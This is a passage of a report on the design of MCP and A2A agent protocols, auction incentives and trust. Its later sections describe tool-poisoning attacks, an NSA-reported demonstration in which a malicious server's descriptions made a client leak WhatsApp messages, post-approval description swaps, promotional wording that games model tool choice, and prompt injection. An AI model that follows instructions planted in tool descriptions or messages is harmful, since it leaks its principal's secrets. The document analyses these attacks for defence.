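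The auction makes growers honest only about cost. A grower whose plums are cheap because they are bruised will win by truthfully bidding a low cost, so the buyer needs a separate check on quality.

### One buyer and one seller

With a single grower, there is no second bid to set the price. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private, and neither side can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then guarantee all four of these: every worthwhile sale happens, both sides do best by reporting honestly, both take part willingly, and no outsider has to add money. The table gives four rules that each fail in a different way when the buyer's value is 10 and the seller's cost is 6, or when one of those figures changes.

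| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The buyer pays the seller's stated cost, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value | The buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10, so someone else must supply 200 for the 50 boxes |
| The same rule, with a compulsory fee on both sides to cover the average subsidy | A seller whose cost is too high to trade pays the fee for nothing and would rather stay away |
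| A fixed price of 8 that either side can refuse | A seller with a cost of 8.50 refuses, although the buyer would pay 10 |
| A price halfway between the stated value and the stated cost | Both sides misstate their figures |

Under the halfway rule used earlier to price the plums, the amount each side will shade its figure can be calculated. Suppose each side knows only that the other's true value or cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* states 2*v*/3 + 2, and a seller with cost *k* states 2*k*/3 + 10/3. At 10 and 6, they state 8.67 and 7.33, and the price is still 8. But if the plums were worth only 7.50 to the buyer, it would state 7. The seller would still state 7.33, so they would miss a sale worth 75.

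The plum auction avoids this problem because the buyer accepts the price that competition sets. A buyer that gambled on a low cost and refused to pay more than 5.90 would lose a worthwhile trade.

Subsidies are a practical problem too. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tests chained auctions in which payments from later agents fund earlier ones. When a buyer in the chain had no competitor, a second-price rule let it pay nothing, and in one case the platform had to contribute $0.88 to pay the seller. Under a first-price rule, the lone buyer cut its bid to almost nothing, and the network collapsed because too little money reached earlier agents. Adding competitors at each step solved the lone-buyer problem. The paper still uses first-price auctions in its later experiments because second-price ones could in theory require unlimited subsidies.

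### Colluding bidders and dishonest auctioneers

The second-price rule protects against a grower that lies alone, but growers can still profit by lying together. If the grower with a cost of 7 agrees to bid 9, the cheapest grower receives 9 a box instead of 7. The buyer pays an extra 100, which the two growers can share. The partner has little reason to break the agreement, since it could only take the order by bidding below 6, at a loss. In a first-price auction, the cheapest grower would have to bid just under 9 to get nearly the same price, and its partner could undercut it and still make a profit.

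Whoever runs the auction can cheat as well. If the buyer's agent collects the sealed bids, it can invent a rival bid of 6.01 and pay the winner 6.01 a box instead of 7, which saves 49.50 on the order. The winner is still paid more than it bid and cannot tell that the price should have been higher.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives this as a reason to consider first-price auctions for markets where AI agents compete to answer users' prompts. The winner pays its own bid, so it can check the price without trusting the platform. An agent can also bid safely without studying its rivals, provided its bid leaves room for its costs. The disadvantage, as with the growers, is that agents that hold out for more profit can lose to agents that would do the job less well or at a higher cost.

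### Auctions between language models

Some recent systems apply the second-price rule to language models. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform on which companies that run models bid for users' queries in reverse second-price auctions. The platform separately learns which providers meet a quality threshold that the user sets. The paper proves that, with high probability, all but a vanishing share of queries go to the cheapest provider that meets the threshold. That provider's profit per query approaches the difference between its average cost and the next-lowest average cost. Users may pay more or less than under today's fixed prices, depending on the competition.

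An auction can also be just a way to organise a team. In *Agora* (2026), the system calculates each agent's bid from a corrected estimate of the agent's confidence in doing the task, along with its price and speed. The agents do not choose what to charge, so they resemble Smith's cooperating processors more than rival growers.

The standards that connect agents do not include rules that remove the incentive to lie. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) observe that neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that a negotiation will be efficient or that agents cannot manipulate it. They propose writing bargaining and auction rules as constraints on A2A messages such as offers, counter-offers and acceptances. A program between the agents checks each message against the rules before passing it on, and can repair one that breaks them.

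The tests used two language models, with 30 trials per condition. Structured bargaining always produced an agreement, but unstructured conversation already did so in about 97% of trials with one model and 93.3% with the other. The checks made outcomes less variable with both models. In a third task, three parties had to divide goods fairly, and they succeeded in only 4.2% of trials.

In their sealed-bid auctions, the right agent won every time. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close. Small errors like these can change the winner when two bidders have similar values. The checking program cannot correct them in a real market, because it has access to a grower's bid but not the grower's cost.

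*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that truthful auctions fail in principle for language models. Its theorem concerns Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which extend the second-price auction to more complicated allocations. These mechanisms assume that each agent has fixed preferences, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. According to the theorem, whatever the payments are, some choice of prompts makes an honest report worse for the agent than a false one.

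This objection is serious if the preferences belong to the model. But a grower's plums cost 6 a box whatever the wording of the agent's instructions, and honest bidding remains the grower's best policy. If the prompt leads the agent to bid 8, the agent has made a mistake at the grower's expense.

Simpler rules may prevent some of these mistakes. People often fail to bid their true values in sealed second-price auctions and do better with a clock that shows a changing price. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) makes the same comparison with language models, using three bidders and the same rules in both formats for who wins and what they pay. For the plums, the clock would start at 10 and fall. Each grower's agent would only have to decide whether it would still sell at the current price, and the auction would end at 7, when the second-cheapest grower dropped out.

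## What MCP and A2A specify and what they leave to trust

MCP and A2A include precautions against dishonest parties that KQML and FIPA-ACL lacked. MCP requires a client to distrust an unfamiliar server's statements about how its tools behave, and A2A requires an agent to authenticate every request it receives. But neither protocol requires parties to tell the truth or offers a remedy to those who are deceived.

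MCP and A2A are both already in wide use. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, and the TypeScript and Python kits have each passed a billion downloads. For A2A, Ghumare reports roughly 25,000 stars on the specification's code repository, in addition to the 150 organisations that back the protocol. None of these figures counts exchanges between agents with different owners. Automated systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, and users can star a repository with one click. The MCP announcement also includes a more direct measure of use from Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, which reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Presumably most of those agents are looking up their own company's data, so nobody involved has much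 reason to lie.

### An MCP exchange

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as the program that runs the buyer's language model. A client inside the host exchanges messages with a server, which offers tools and data. In the plum sale, the grower might run a server that gives prices and takes orders.

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next for 30 March 2027. Earlier versions began with a handshake that opened a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both, so a "session" is now just a series of separate requests, each of which states its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a typical series runs as follows:

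1. The client sends a *tools/list* request.
2. The server returns its list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. The grower's server might list *quote_plums*, with the description "Returns today's price and grade" and one input, the number of boxes.
3. The host adds the list to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model reads the descriptions along with its user's request and decides which tool to use.
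4. The client sends a *tools/call* request with the name of the tool and the input, 50 boxes.
5. The server runs its own program and returns a result, such as a price of 8 and the grade "sound".
6. The client passes the result to the model, which reads it in the same context as its user's instructions.

The grower controls both the description in step 2 and the result in step 5, and can word either to its own advantage. It can also show different tools to different customers, because the list may depend on the client's credentials. A small buyer might never learn that the grower's server has a discount tool for supermarkets.

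A server may also publish a schema for its results. If it does, it must follow the schema, and the client should check that it has. The grower's schema could require the price to be a number and the grade to be one of three words. The grade "sound" would pass that check whether or not the fruit is bruised, just as KQML's software would transmit a price of 41 the same way as a price of 14.

Other precautions depend on the user. A host should let its user refuse any tool call and should show the inputs before sending them, in case they include something private. If the grower's tool had an input for "maximum price", an attentive buyer could stop the model from sending 10. The server can also answer a call by asking for more information, which gives the grower another chance to ask about the buyer's budget. The client then repeats the call with the answers attached.

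MCP servers should name themselves in every result, but the Python SDK documentation (Model Context Protocol, *mcp types*) describes the name as "self-reported and unverified" and rules out using it for security. Tool names are no more reliable, since they only have to be unique within one server. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment assistant connected to two servers that offer a tool with the same name, one belonging to an approved payment company and the other to an attacker. MCP has no standard cryptographic link between a tool and its provider, so the client has to choose between the two tools by its own rule and may send the payment request to the attacker.

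### What a hint is worth if nobody can trust it

A server can attach annotations to the tools it lists. Four of these annotations describe a tool's behaviour, and each has a default that applies if the server omits it.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
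| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside sources or parties | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

The MCP specification requires clients to treat all annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust.

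The grower in the plum sale could profit from a false annotation. Suppose the grower's server labels its ordering tool idempotent when it is not. The buyer's client orders 50 boxes at 8, the connection fails before a reply arrives, and the client retries because the label implies a retry is safe. The buyer owes 800 instead of 400, and the grower gains an extra 100. A client that ignored the label would have checked for an existing order first.

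The maintainers argued about this problem before they adopted the hints, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a hint it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint in the March 2025 specification, made distrust the default, and left each client to decide how much to trust a hint based on what it knows about the server.

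The cautious defaults work like a buyer's assumption that a grower without a certificate has the worst fruit. But that assumption draws out the truth only if nobody can forge a certificate, and any server can send a false annotation. If a client applies the defaults strictly, only favourable annotations change its behaviour, by relaxing its precautions, and a dishonest server operator would want to send those. An admission that a tool is destructive would be believable, but a strict client already treats the tool that way.

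Clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and many servers have no annotations. Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. Annotations are more useful when one organisation runs both the client and the server, because it can base its security policy on them.

By the time of the post, developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations or related features. The maintainers drew up questions for judging such proposals, including "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint helps a client decide what to do and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its supporters are asking for a contract. The maintainers would put contracts in the authorisation system, the transport or the runtime (the environment in which the tool runs). For example, someone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data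 should restrict its network access rather than rely on a label.

All four hints describe what a tool does, not whether its answers are true. The grower's *quote_plums* could be correctly labelled read-only and still report bruised plums as sound.

### An A2A exchange

In A2A, the agent that receives a task decides how to do it. It describes itself in an Agent Card, a file it usually publishes at a fixed address on its own website. The specification requires the card to include the agent's name, a description, the addresses where it accepts requests, its capabilities and its skills. The card may also include a signature.

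Capabilities are optional protocol features, such as sending live updates during a task. A client can easily test them. If an agent's card claims live updates, one request will show whether they work. An agent whose card does not claim them must answer such a request with an error.

Skills are harder to test. A skill has an identifier, a name, a description, tags and optional example requests. The grower's card could list "Supply fresh plums", with the tags "fruit" and "wholesale" and the example "Quote for 50 boxes". A2A doesn't define "fresh" or "supply". The specification describes skills as things an agent is "likely to succeed at". Ghumare compares the examples to advertising copy and points out that, without defined meanings, a client has to match tasks to agents by asking a language model or keeping its own table.

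A2A has no standard registry of agents either. A client that does not already know the grower's website can search a catalogue, but it has to choose which catalogue to trust. Nobody has the authority to remove a dishonest grower from every catalogue.

Once the buyer's agent has the card, the sale could go like this:

| Step | What happens | State of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's agent sends a message asking for 50 boxes of sound plums | Submitted, then working |
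| 2 | The grower's agent offers a price of 8 and asks whether delivery on day 5 would suit | Input required |
| 3 | The buyer's agent accepts, in a message with the same task number | Working |
| 4 | The grower's agent asks for permission to reserve a slot at the buyer's loading dock | Authorisation required |
| 5 | A manager approves, and the buyer's agent supplies a credential through a separate channel | Working |
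| 6 | The grower's agent returns an order confirmation | Completed |

The confirmation is an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Agents should use messages to discuss the work and artifacts to deliver it. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. An agent can answer a simple question with a single message, without creating a task.

An A2A message has no performative. It only identifies its sender as the "user" or the "agent" and contains text, files or structured data. The words "8 a box" could therefore be an offer or a report of the going rate. Language models can usually infer which from the context, but if two agents disagree, there is no standard definition to decide which reading is correct.

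The states are also claims by an interested party, the grower's agent. In the example, it reports the task as completed when it sends the confirmation, days before any plums arrive. In a commitment log, the seller's obligation would end only on delivery. The grower's agent may also reject a task after starting it, if it decides it cannot or will not continue, and A2A sets no penalty for this.

A finished task accepts no further messages. If the buyer finds bruised fruit in the boxes, its agent has to start a new task to complain. The new message can refer to the old task, but the grower's agent is free to reject it. The grower's agent also decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and under the specification, clients should not assume that important ones will be there, so a buyer that might end up in a dispute should keep its own copy of everything.

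### Permission in the middle of a task

The request for permission in step 4 uses a state that lets an agent pause when it needs a credential or a person's approval. The other agent can grant the request, refuse it or negotiate. If that agent is working for a third party, it can pause its own task and pass the request on, until the request reaches someone with the authority to decide.

Under A2A, the pause itself does not authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare explains that the credential should travel by a separate channel because every agent along the chain could read it if it were in the messages.

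However, the protocol does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says A2A omits this deliberately, because defining it would require verifiable agent identities and task-specific permissions, which A2A does not supply. In the plum sale, the manager may think the approval covers one delivery slot, while the grower's agent keeps using the credential to see which of its competitors are delivering that week. The buyer's systems would have to prevent this, for example by issuing a credential that expires after one booking.

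### Agents that keep their methods private

A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. The buyer's agent can see the card, messages, task states and artifacts of the grower's agent, but not its model, memory, tools or plans. The A2A project's home page describes this opacity as a way to protect intellectual property.

Competitors have good reason to want this. The buyer would not connect to its suppliers if doing so revealed its price ceiling, and a grower would not want other growers to copy how it sets prices. The authenticated version of the Agent Card gives them some more privacy by letting an agent show certain skills only to clients that have logged in. A grower can therefore hide its wholesale terms from anyone without an account.

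But this privacy also rules out sincerity tests that require access to an agent's program or its model's internal activity. A buyer dealing with opaque agents has to judge them by what they send and deliver. The design also keeps secret only what an agent does not write down, so it won't help if the buyer's model mentions its ceiling in a message.

### What changed after FIPA-ACL

| | KQML | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
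|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a message means | A *tell* reports what the sender believes, in Labrou and Finin's account | An *inform* expresses a belief and the intention that the receiver share it | A call asks a server to run a tool, and a result is the data that comes back | A message holds text, files or data for the other agent to interpret |
| Who the standard assumes is honest | All agents, to the best of their ability | All agents, by definition | Servers the client has chosen to trust | Nobody in particular, as each agent decides whom to deal with |
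| What others can check | Form, and whether a reply fits the conversation | Form | Form, and the caller's permissions | Form, identity, and whether the task's state allows the message |
| What happens after a false statement | Nothing | Nothing, and the receiver should believe the sender was sincere | Nothing, unless the client stops using the server | Nothing, unless the client finds another agent |

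The second row shows the main improvement. FIPA-ACL required a buyer's agent to believe that the seller believed its own claims, whereas MCP does not require a client to believe anything an unfamiliar server tells it. This makes MCP a much safer starting point for an agent that deals with rivals.

The first row shows that the newer protocols no longer mark which messages are assertions. In FIPA-ACL, "the plums are sound" arrived in a message marked as an assertion, and Singh could propose that such a message commits its sender to the truth of the content. In A2A, the same words arrive as text that could be an assertion, an estimate or sales talk. Before a marketplace could fine growers for false assertions, its members would have to agree on which messages count as assertions.

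Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 protocols. Most of the protocols are increasingly good at delivering messages and defining their format, but do little to make sure that two agents understand a message the same way. In the survey's example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, but the surveyed protocols leave developers to handle such questions in prompts and custom code. This criticism seems slightly overstated for A2A, whose "input required" state gives an agent a standard way to ask, although no rule specifies when it should. Better clarification would mainly prevent miscoordination, rather than lies by a grower that understands the question.

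### The case for leaving truth to other layers

The designers reply that guarantees belong elsewhere. MCP's maintainers assign them to authorisation, transport and the runtime. A2A relies on ordinary web security to establish who is calling and leaves each agent to set its own policy on what callers may do. Ghumare notes that a separate protocol, which runs alongside A2A, handles payment. The web is a good precedent for this division. Its protocols do not require a shop's website to be truthful, and online trade depends on banks, reviews and consumer law instead. A small protocol is also easier to adopt, and the older languages suffered from being complicated.

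The reply is strongest when the harm would occur on the client's own machines. A tool that runs without access to the user's files cannot delete them, regardless of its annotation. But a runtime cannot ensure that the plums are in good condition. For a claim about goods, the other layer has to be something like an inspection, a warranty or payment held until delivery, and neither protocol's core defines how to connect a message to one.

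A2A does let developers add definitions through extensions. An agent can declare an extension on its card and mark it as required. If a request then needs the extension and the client has not declared support for it, the agent must return an error. In one of the specification's examples, an extension attaches sources to the claims in a climate report, including the passage that supports each claim. Fruit traders could publish an extension under which every quoted price is a binding offer and every stated grade is a warranty. The bargaining rules that Albayaydh and Zhao propose for A2A messages could also be published as an extension. Such extensions would only help among traders whose agents support them. MCP's maintainers likewise say that off-the-shelf clients do not read custom fields in tool definitions.

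### Trust in MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP

Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP and A2A with two less established protocols. Agora (unrelated to the auction system of the same name) lets agents agree on a communication format by exchanging documents that describe it. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) connects agents across organisations and gives each agent a cryptographic identifier, so it can prove its identity without a central authority.

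| Protocol | How an agent establishes its identity | What others still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Clients recognise a server by its name and description | That a tool comes from the provider they expect |
| A2A | Agents log in with standard web credentials | That the claims on an Agent Card are accurate |
| Agora | Agents name themselves, and proof is optional | The name, and the documents that set the format |
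| ANP | Agents prove control of a cryptographic identifier | That agents have the capabilities they declare |

The study examines twelve weaknesses over three stages of an agent or tool's life: setup, operation, and updates. For each protocol, it rates a weakness's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two ratings, counting a score of 6 or more as high risk. No protocol is low-risk throughout, but MCP and Agora generally score worst. A2A falls in the middle during setup and operation because its credentials limit how far an attacker can get. ANP does best during setup, with low to medium risk, and remains relatively safe during updates.

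These ratings are judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on records of real attacks, since the protocols were too new to have many. Some ratings are also out of date. For instance, the study marks A2A down for unsigned Agent Cards, but version 1.0 supports signatures without requiring them.

The twelve weaknesses include impersonation, excessive permissions, tampering and leaked data. None of them covers an agent that proves its identity, stays within its permissions and lies about its goods, such as a grower on ANP that describes bruised plums as sound.

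## Tool descriptions and Agent Cards written by parties with something to gain

A buyer's agent has to choose a grower before it can ask for plums, and it often has only the growers' own descriptions to go on. KQML agents also relied on self-descriptions. An agent sent an *advertise* message to a facilitator, a program that introduced agents to each other, to say which requests it would handle. Another agent could then ask the facilitator to recommend a supplier, or to pass the request on as a broker. The facilitator didn't check whether advertisements were true, so a grower with no plums could have advertised that it took plum orders. But the grower would have gained nothing by praising its fruit, because the facilitator only matched the formal content of requests and advertisements.

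A language model reads MCP tool descriptions and A2A Agent Cards as ordinary prose, so the style of a description can affect its choice as well as the facts. Providers can exploit this in several ways:

- **Promotion** is wording that makes a model prefer one tool to another that does the same job.
- **Hidden instructions** are commands in a description that a model may follow before it calls any tool.
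- **Later changes** are alterations that a provider makes to a description, or to the tool behind it, after the user has approved it.

### How much wording changes a model's choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much editing a tool's description changes how often models use it. They took questions from a standard test of tool use, gave the model two copies of the tool it needed, and edited the description of one copy. They ran every case in both orders because models tend to pick whichever tool comes first. With two unedited copies, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For each model, the table shows the number of correct uses of the edited copy divided by the number for the original.

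| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that calls the tool the most effective and urges its use | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All of these together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

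An example in a tool's description could help a model use the tool properly, yet it had the smallest effect on GPT-4.1. Unsupported praise had the largest effect of any single edit on both models, and it also worked on all ten models in a wider comparison. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most susceptible, using the praised tools over 17 times as often as their competitors.

Promotion also works against more competitors. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one promoted MCP server against five rivals that did the same job, using eight kinds of server and five models. A random choice would have picked the promoted server about 17% of the time. When its description began with a claim to be the best tool, the models chose it every time in most combinations of model and server type. With subtler wording modelled on advertising, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 92% of the time, but GPT-4o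 only 22%. These figures are rough because there were only ten queries for each kind of server.

A provider can also improve its wording by trial and error. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly revised a tool's name and description, using data on how often agents chose it. Each tool competed with four equivalents and started with about 20% of the choices. After up to ten revisions, its average share ranged from 34% with Llama 3.1 to 82% with DeepSeek. A provider could do this without making any clearly false claim.

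Models choose some tools more often than others even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a choice between existing tools that could do the same job. Depending on the model, between 25% and 37% of the choices would have had to go to a different tool for all the tools to be chosen equally often. The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description resembled the user's request. Promotional wording had little consistent effect.

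Differences in study design may explain why that last result seems to contradict the experiments with edited descriptions. Faghih and colleagues compared tools that were identical apart from the edit, whereas existing descriptions differ in many ways at once. Blankenstein and colleagues also had only 50 tools, and few of the descriptions may have been as promotional as the edited ones. Promotion probably matters most between close substitutes, such as two growers selling the same variety of plum.

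Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid A2A Agent Cards. Two reviewers labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was a case of promotion, stating that its cryptocurrency analysis agent should be the top recommendation for such work. However, the reviewers judged only the text, so a modestly worded card would count as benign even if the provider delivered something worse than it described.

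### Why honest providers also exaggerate

Providers that charge per call earn more when agents choose them. Wang and colleagues estimate that blunt praise in its tool description could bring one web-search server about $248,000 a year at its competitors' expense, although the figure depends on guesses, such as 1% of users paying.

Suppose two growers have equally good plums, and buyers' agents place 16 orders a month, each worth 100 in profit to the grower that wins it. If both growers write plain descriptions, they get eight orders each. If only one promotes itself, suppose it gets 14 orders and its rival gets two, which is close to the effect of one sentence of praise in Faghih and colleagues' study. Promotion costs 100 a month because the grower has to keep testing its wording on new models. Each cell in the table below gives grower A's monthly profit, then grower B's.

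| | Grower B writes plainly | Grower B promotes |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower A writes plainly** | 800, 800 | 200, 1,300 |
| **Grower A promotes** | 1,300, 200 | 700, 700 |

Grower A earns 500 more by promoting itself, whatever grower B does. The same is true for grower B, so both promote themselves, and each ends up with 100 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A grower that refuses to exaggerate loses three-quarters of its profit to a rival that does. Buyers can lose too, since a grower with bruised plums could win 14 of the 16 orders by exaggerating.

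If promotion cost nothing, the growers in this example would be no worse off when both did it. But *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found that sellers can harm each other even without that cost. The researchers asked two AI search services, Bing and Perplexity, to recommend one of four products, and varied how many of the products' web pages contained manipulative text. Each seller had a reason to add such text, but when many did, all the products did worse in the recommendations.

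Making promotion less effective does not necessarily remove the incentive. Suppose a filter reduces the promoter's share from 14 of the 16 orders to 12. The promoter still earns 1,100, compared with 800 for writing plainly. Promotion stops paying only when that share falls to nine. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) similarly finds, in a model where sellers meet repeatedly, that limiting how often manipulation succeeds does little to discourage it. The paper recommends making manipulation more expensive and rewarding sellers that cooperate over the long term.

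A crowded market might be different. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave six of eight competing servers promotional descriptions. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plainly described server every time, and their outputs gave a preference for the most straightforward tool as the reason. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose promoted servers. If most buyers used models like the first three, a grower would do better to write plainly once its rivals had started to exaggerate. But the test covered only servers that tell the time, so it is weak evidence that widespread exaggeration discourages more of it.

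### Instructions inside a description

A model reads tool descriptions before it picks a tool, so any instructions hidden in them reach it before it calls anything. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on real MCP servers, calls this attack "tool poisoning", a term from the security company Invariant Labs. The model treats the malicious instructions as a necessary step in using the tool.

The poisoned tool may never need to run, because its description can change how the model uses tools from other servers. For example, a buyer's agent might be connected to a grower's server and to the buyer's own accounts. A poisoned description on the grower's server could lead the model to look up the buyer's budget and include it in a request for a quote. Each call might look routine to someone who approves the calls one at a time.

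The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that was also connected to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages without the user's notice or approval. The attack did not require the trusted server to be malicious or broken.

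The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how common it is. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports a search of mcp.so, a public registry of MCP servers, that found six suspicious descriptions. Four were proofs of concept, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to use. This suggests that hidden instructions were rare in this registry in 2025, although the search could have missed attacks its designers did not anticipate.

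### Changes after approval

A grower's server might offer a harmless quote tool when the buyer approves it, then a month later add a required input for the buyer's maximum price. The client may not notice because, as *ETDI* (2025) explains, clients often approve a tool by its name and do not recheck its full definition before each use. If the name stays the same, the user may see no new request for approval. The provider can also change the program behind the tool without changing the description.

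The NSA warns that a server can often gain capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often do not know. Many such changes are harmless improvements, which makes the malicious ones harder to spot. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it with the malicious one after its second use, so even a user who had read the original carefully would have been deceived.

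### Which remedies work against which problem

| Remedy | Promotion | Hidden instructions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each description with the approved copy | No | No, if they were in the approved copy | Yes, if the text changes |
| Use a curated registry | Mainly blunt claims | Yes, if reviewers notice them | Only if reviewers check new versions |
| Rewrite descriptions in neutral language | Partly | Not reliably | No |
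| Choose at random among suitable tools | Yes, between tools that can do the job | No | No |
| Run neutral trials | Yes | No | Only if testers repeat them |
| Select by record of performance | Yes | No | Only after poor results appear |

To detect later changes, a client can store a copy or cryptographic fingerprint of the approved description and input schema, and ask the user to approve the tool again if the server sends something different. *ETDI* proposes stronger tool definitions for this purpose. The check does not depend on a model's judgement, and it would have detected the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It would not detect a grower that kept the same description but changed its program to quote higher prices to regular customers. Users may also stop reading these requests if most changes are harmless.

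The NSA's advice relies more on reviewing servers before anyone uses them. It recommends that organisations do the following:

- Choose projects that someone still maintains.
- Apply their strictest code audit to MCP servers.
- Run servers locally when possible, and list approved ones in an internal registry.
- Keep an inventory of deployed tools, with version numbers and known security problems.
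- Be cautious about letting agents discover tools automatically, unless they can verify where a tool comes from or check its authorisation.

This is good advice for a company that installs software on its own machines. It is harder to follow with a supplier's remote server, because the supplier has no reason to let a buyer audit the code that sets its prices.

A registry can at least use language models to help review descriptions. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign Agent Cards and asked nine models to find the manipulated ones. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, while Mistral Nemo caught only 33.7%. On the 310 cards from the internet, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the human reviewers distrusted, along with 14 they considered benign. Two other models caught all 28 but also flagged nearly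 half of the benign cards, so a registry that relied on either would reject many honest providers.

Most of these models miss promotional claims more often than direct instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, found every altered card with direct instructions but only 75% of those with promotional claims. The study measured whether the reviewing models noticed manipulation, not whether a buyer's agent would have fallen for it. A signature does not rule out manipulation, because a provider can sign a misleading card. Ordinary-looking text can also get past a registry's scanners. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports that GPT-5 selected malicious tools up to 92% of the time, while detectors flagged at most 4.25% of those tools' descriptions.

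A client can have a model rewrite promotional descriptions in neutral language before choosing a tool, rather than reject them. Sneh and colleagues found that this worked well against stock praise. On Grok 3 Mini, the share of choices that went to a praised tool fell from 89% to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Rewriting worked less well when a model had refined the description by trial and error. On DeepSeek, tools with these descriptions still received 49% of choices, down from 82%. One possible reason is that the client rewrote only the descriptions, and a tool's name also influences the choice.

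Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a smaller model list the tools that can do the job, then choosing among them at random. In their tests, the smaller model found 89% of the suitable tools and almost never included an unsuitable one, and the final choices were spread much more evenly. This removes most of the reward for promotion, but the smaller model still relies on what providers say they can do. In a market with two growers, one that falsely claims to sell sound plums could get onto the list and receive half the orders. That is still better for the buyer than sending it 14 orders out of 16, but the buyer would do better if it knew which grower's plums were bruised.

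The buyer could find out through a neutral trial, in which it or a tester it trusts gives each grower the same small order and compares the fruit. Faghih and colleagues' study is indirect evidence that trials would help, since its identical tools would have scored equally in a trial whatever their descriptions claimed. Random selection can serve as a cheap trial if the buyer records what each grower delivers. However, a grower that recognises the tester can send its best boxes, and Mittal's warning about collusion between providers and testers also applies.

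Faghih and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving models a record of each tool's past behaviour. Other agents would supply the information, and a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine it. Such a record would reduce the advantage of exaggerated wording and, unlike random selection, would direct more orders to growers with better plums. But it offers little protection against hidden instructions, which can cause harm before there are any results to record. A provider could also build up a good record and then change its tool. New growers would have no record, so buyers would need to give them some orders at random to find out whether their plums are good.

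## Messages that redirect an agent or draw out its principal's secrets

Once a buyer's agent has chosen a grower, it has to read whatever the grower's agent sends. A KQML agent could be lied to, but a stranger could hardly make it follow an unwanted order, because the buyer's own programmer had written the handlers for each message. A *tell* might put a false grade into the buyer's records, but it could not make the program send out the buyer's accounts unless the programmer had provided for that.

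An agent based on a language model reads its principal's instructions, the other agent's messages and the results of its tools as one stretch of text, and has to infer which parts to obey. Suppose the grower's agent writes that the plums are sound and that buyers confirm their budget before reserving a delivery slot. In FIPA's terms this is an *inform*, but the buyer's agent may respond as if its own principal had told it to state the budget. Text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. MCP is vulnerable to it because, according to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), the application that runs the model adds a server's replies to the model's context as trusted input by default.

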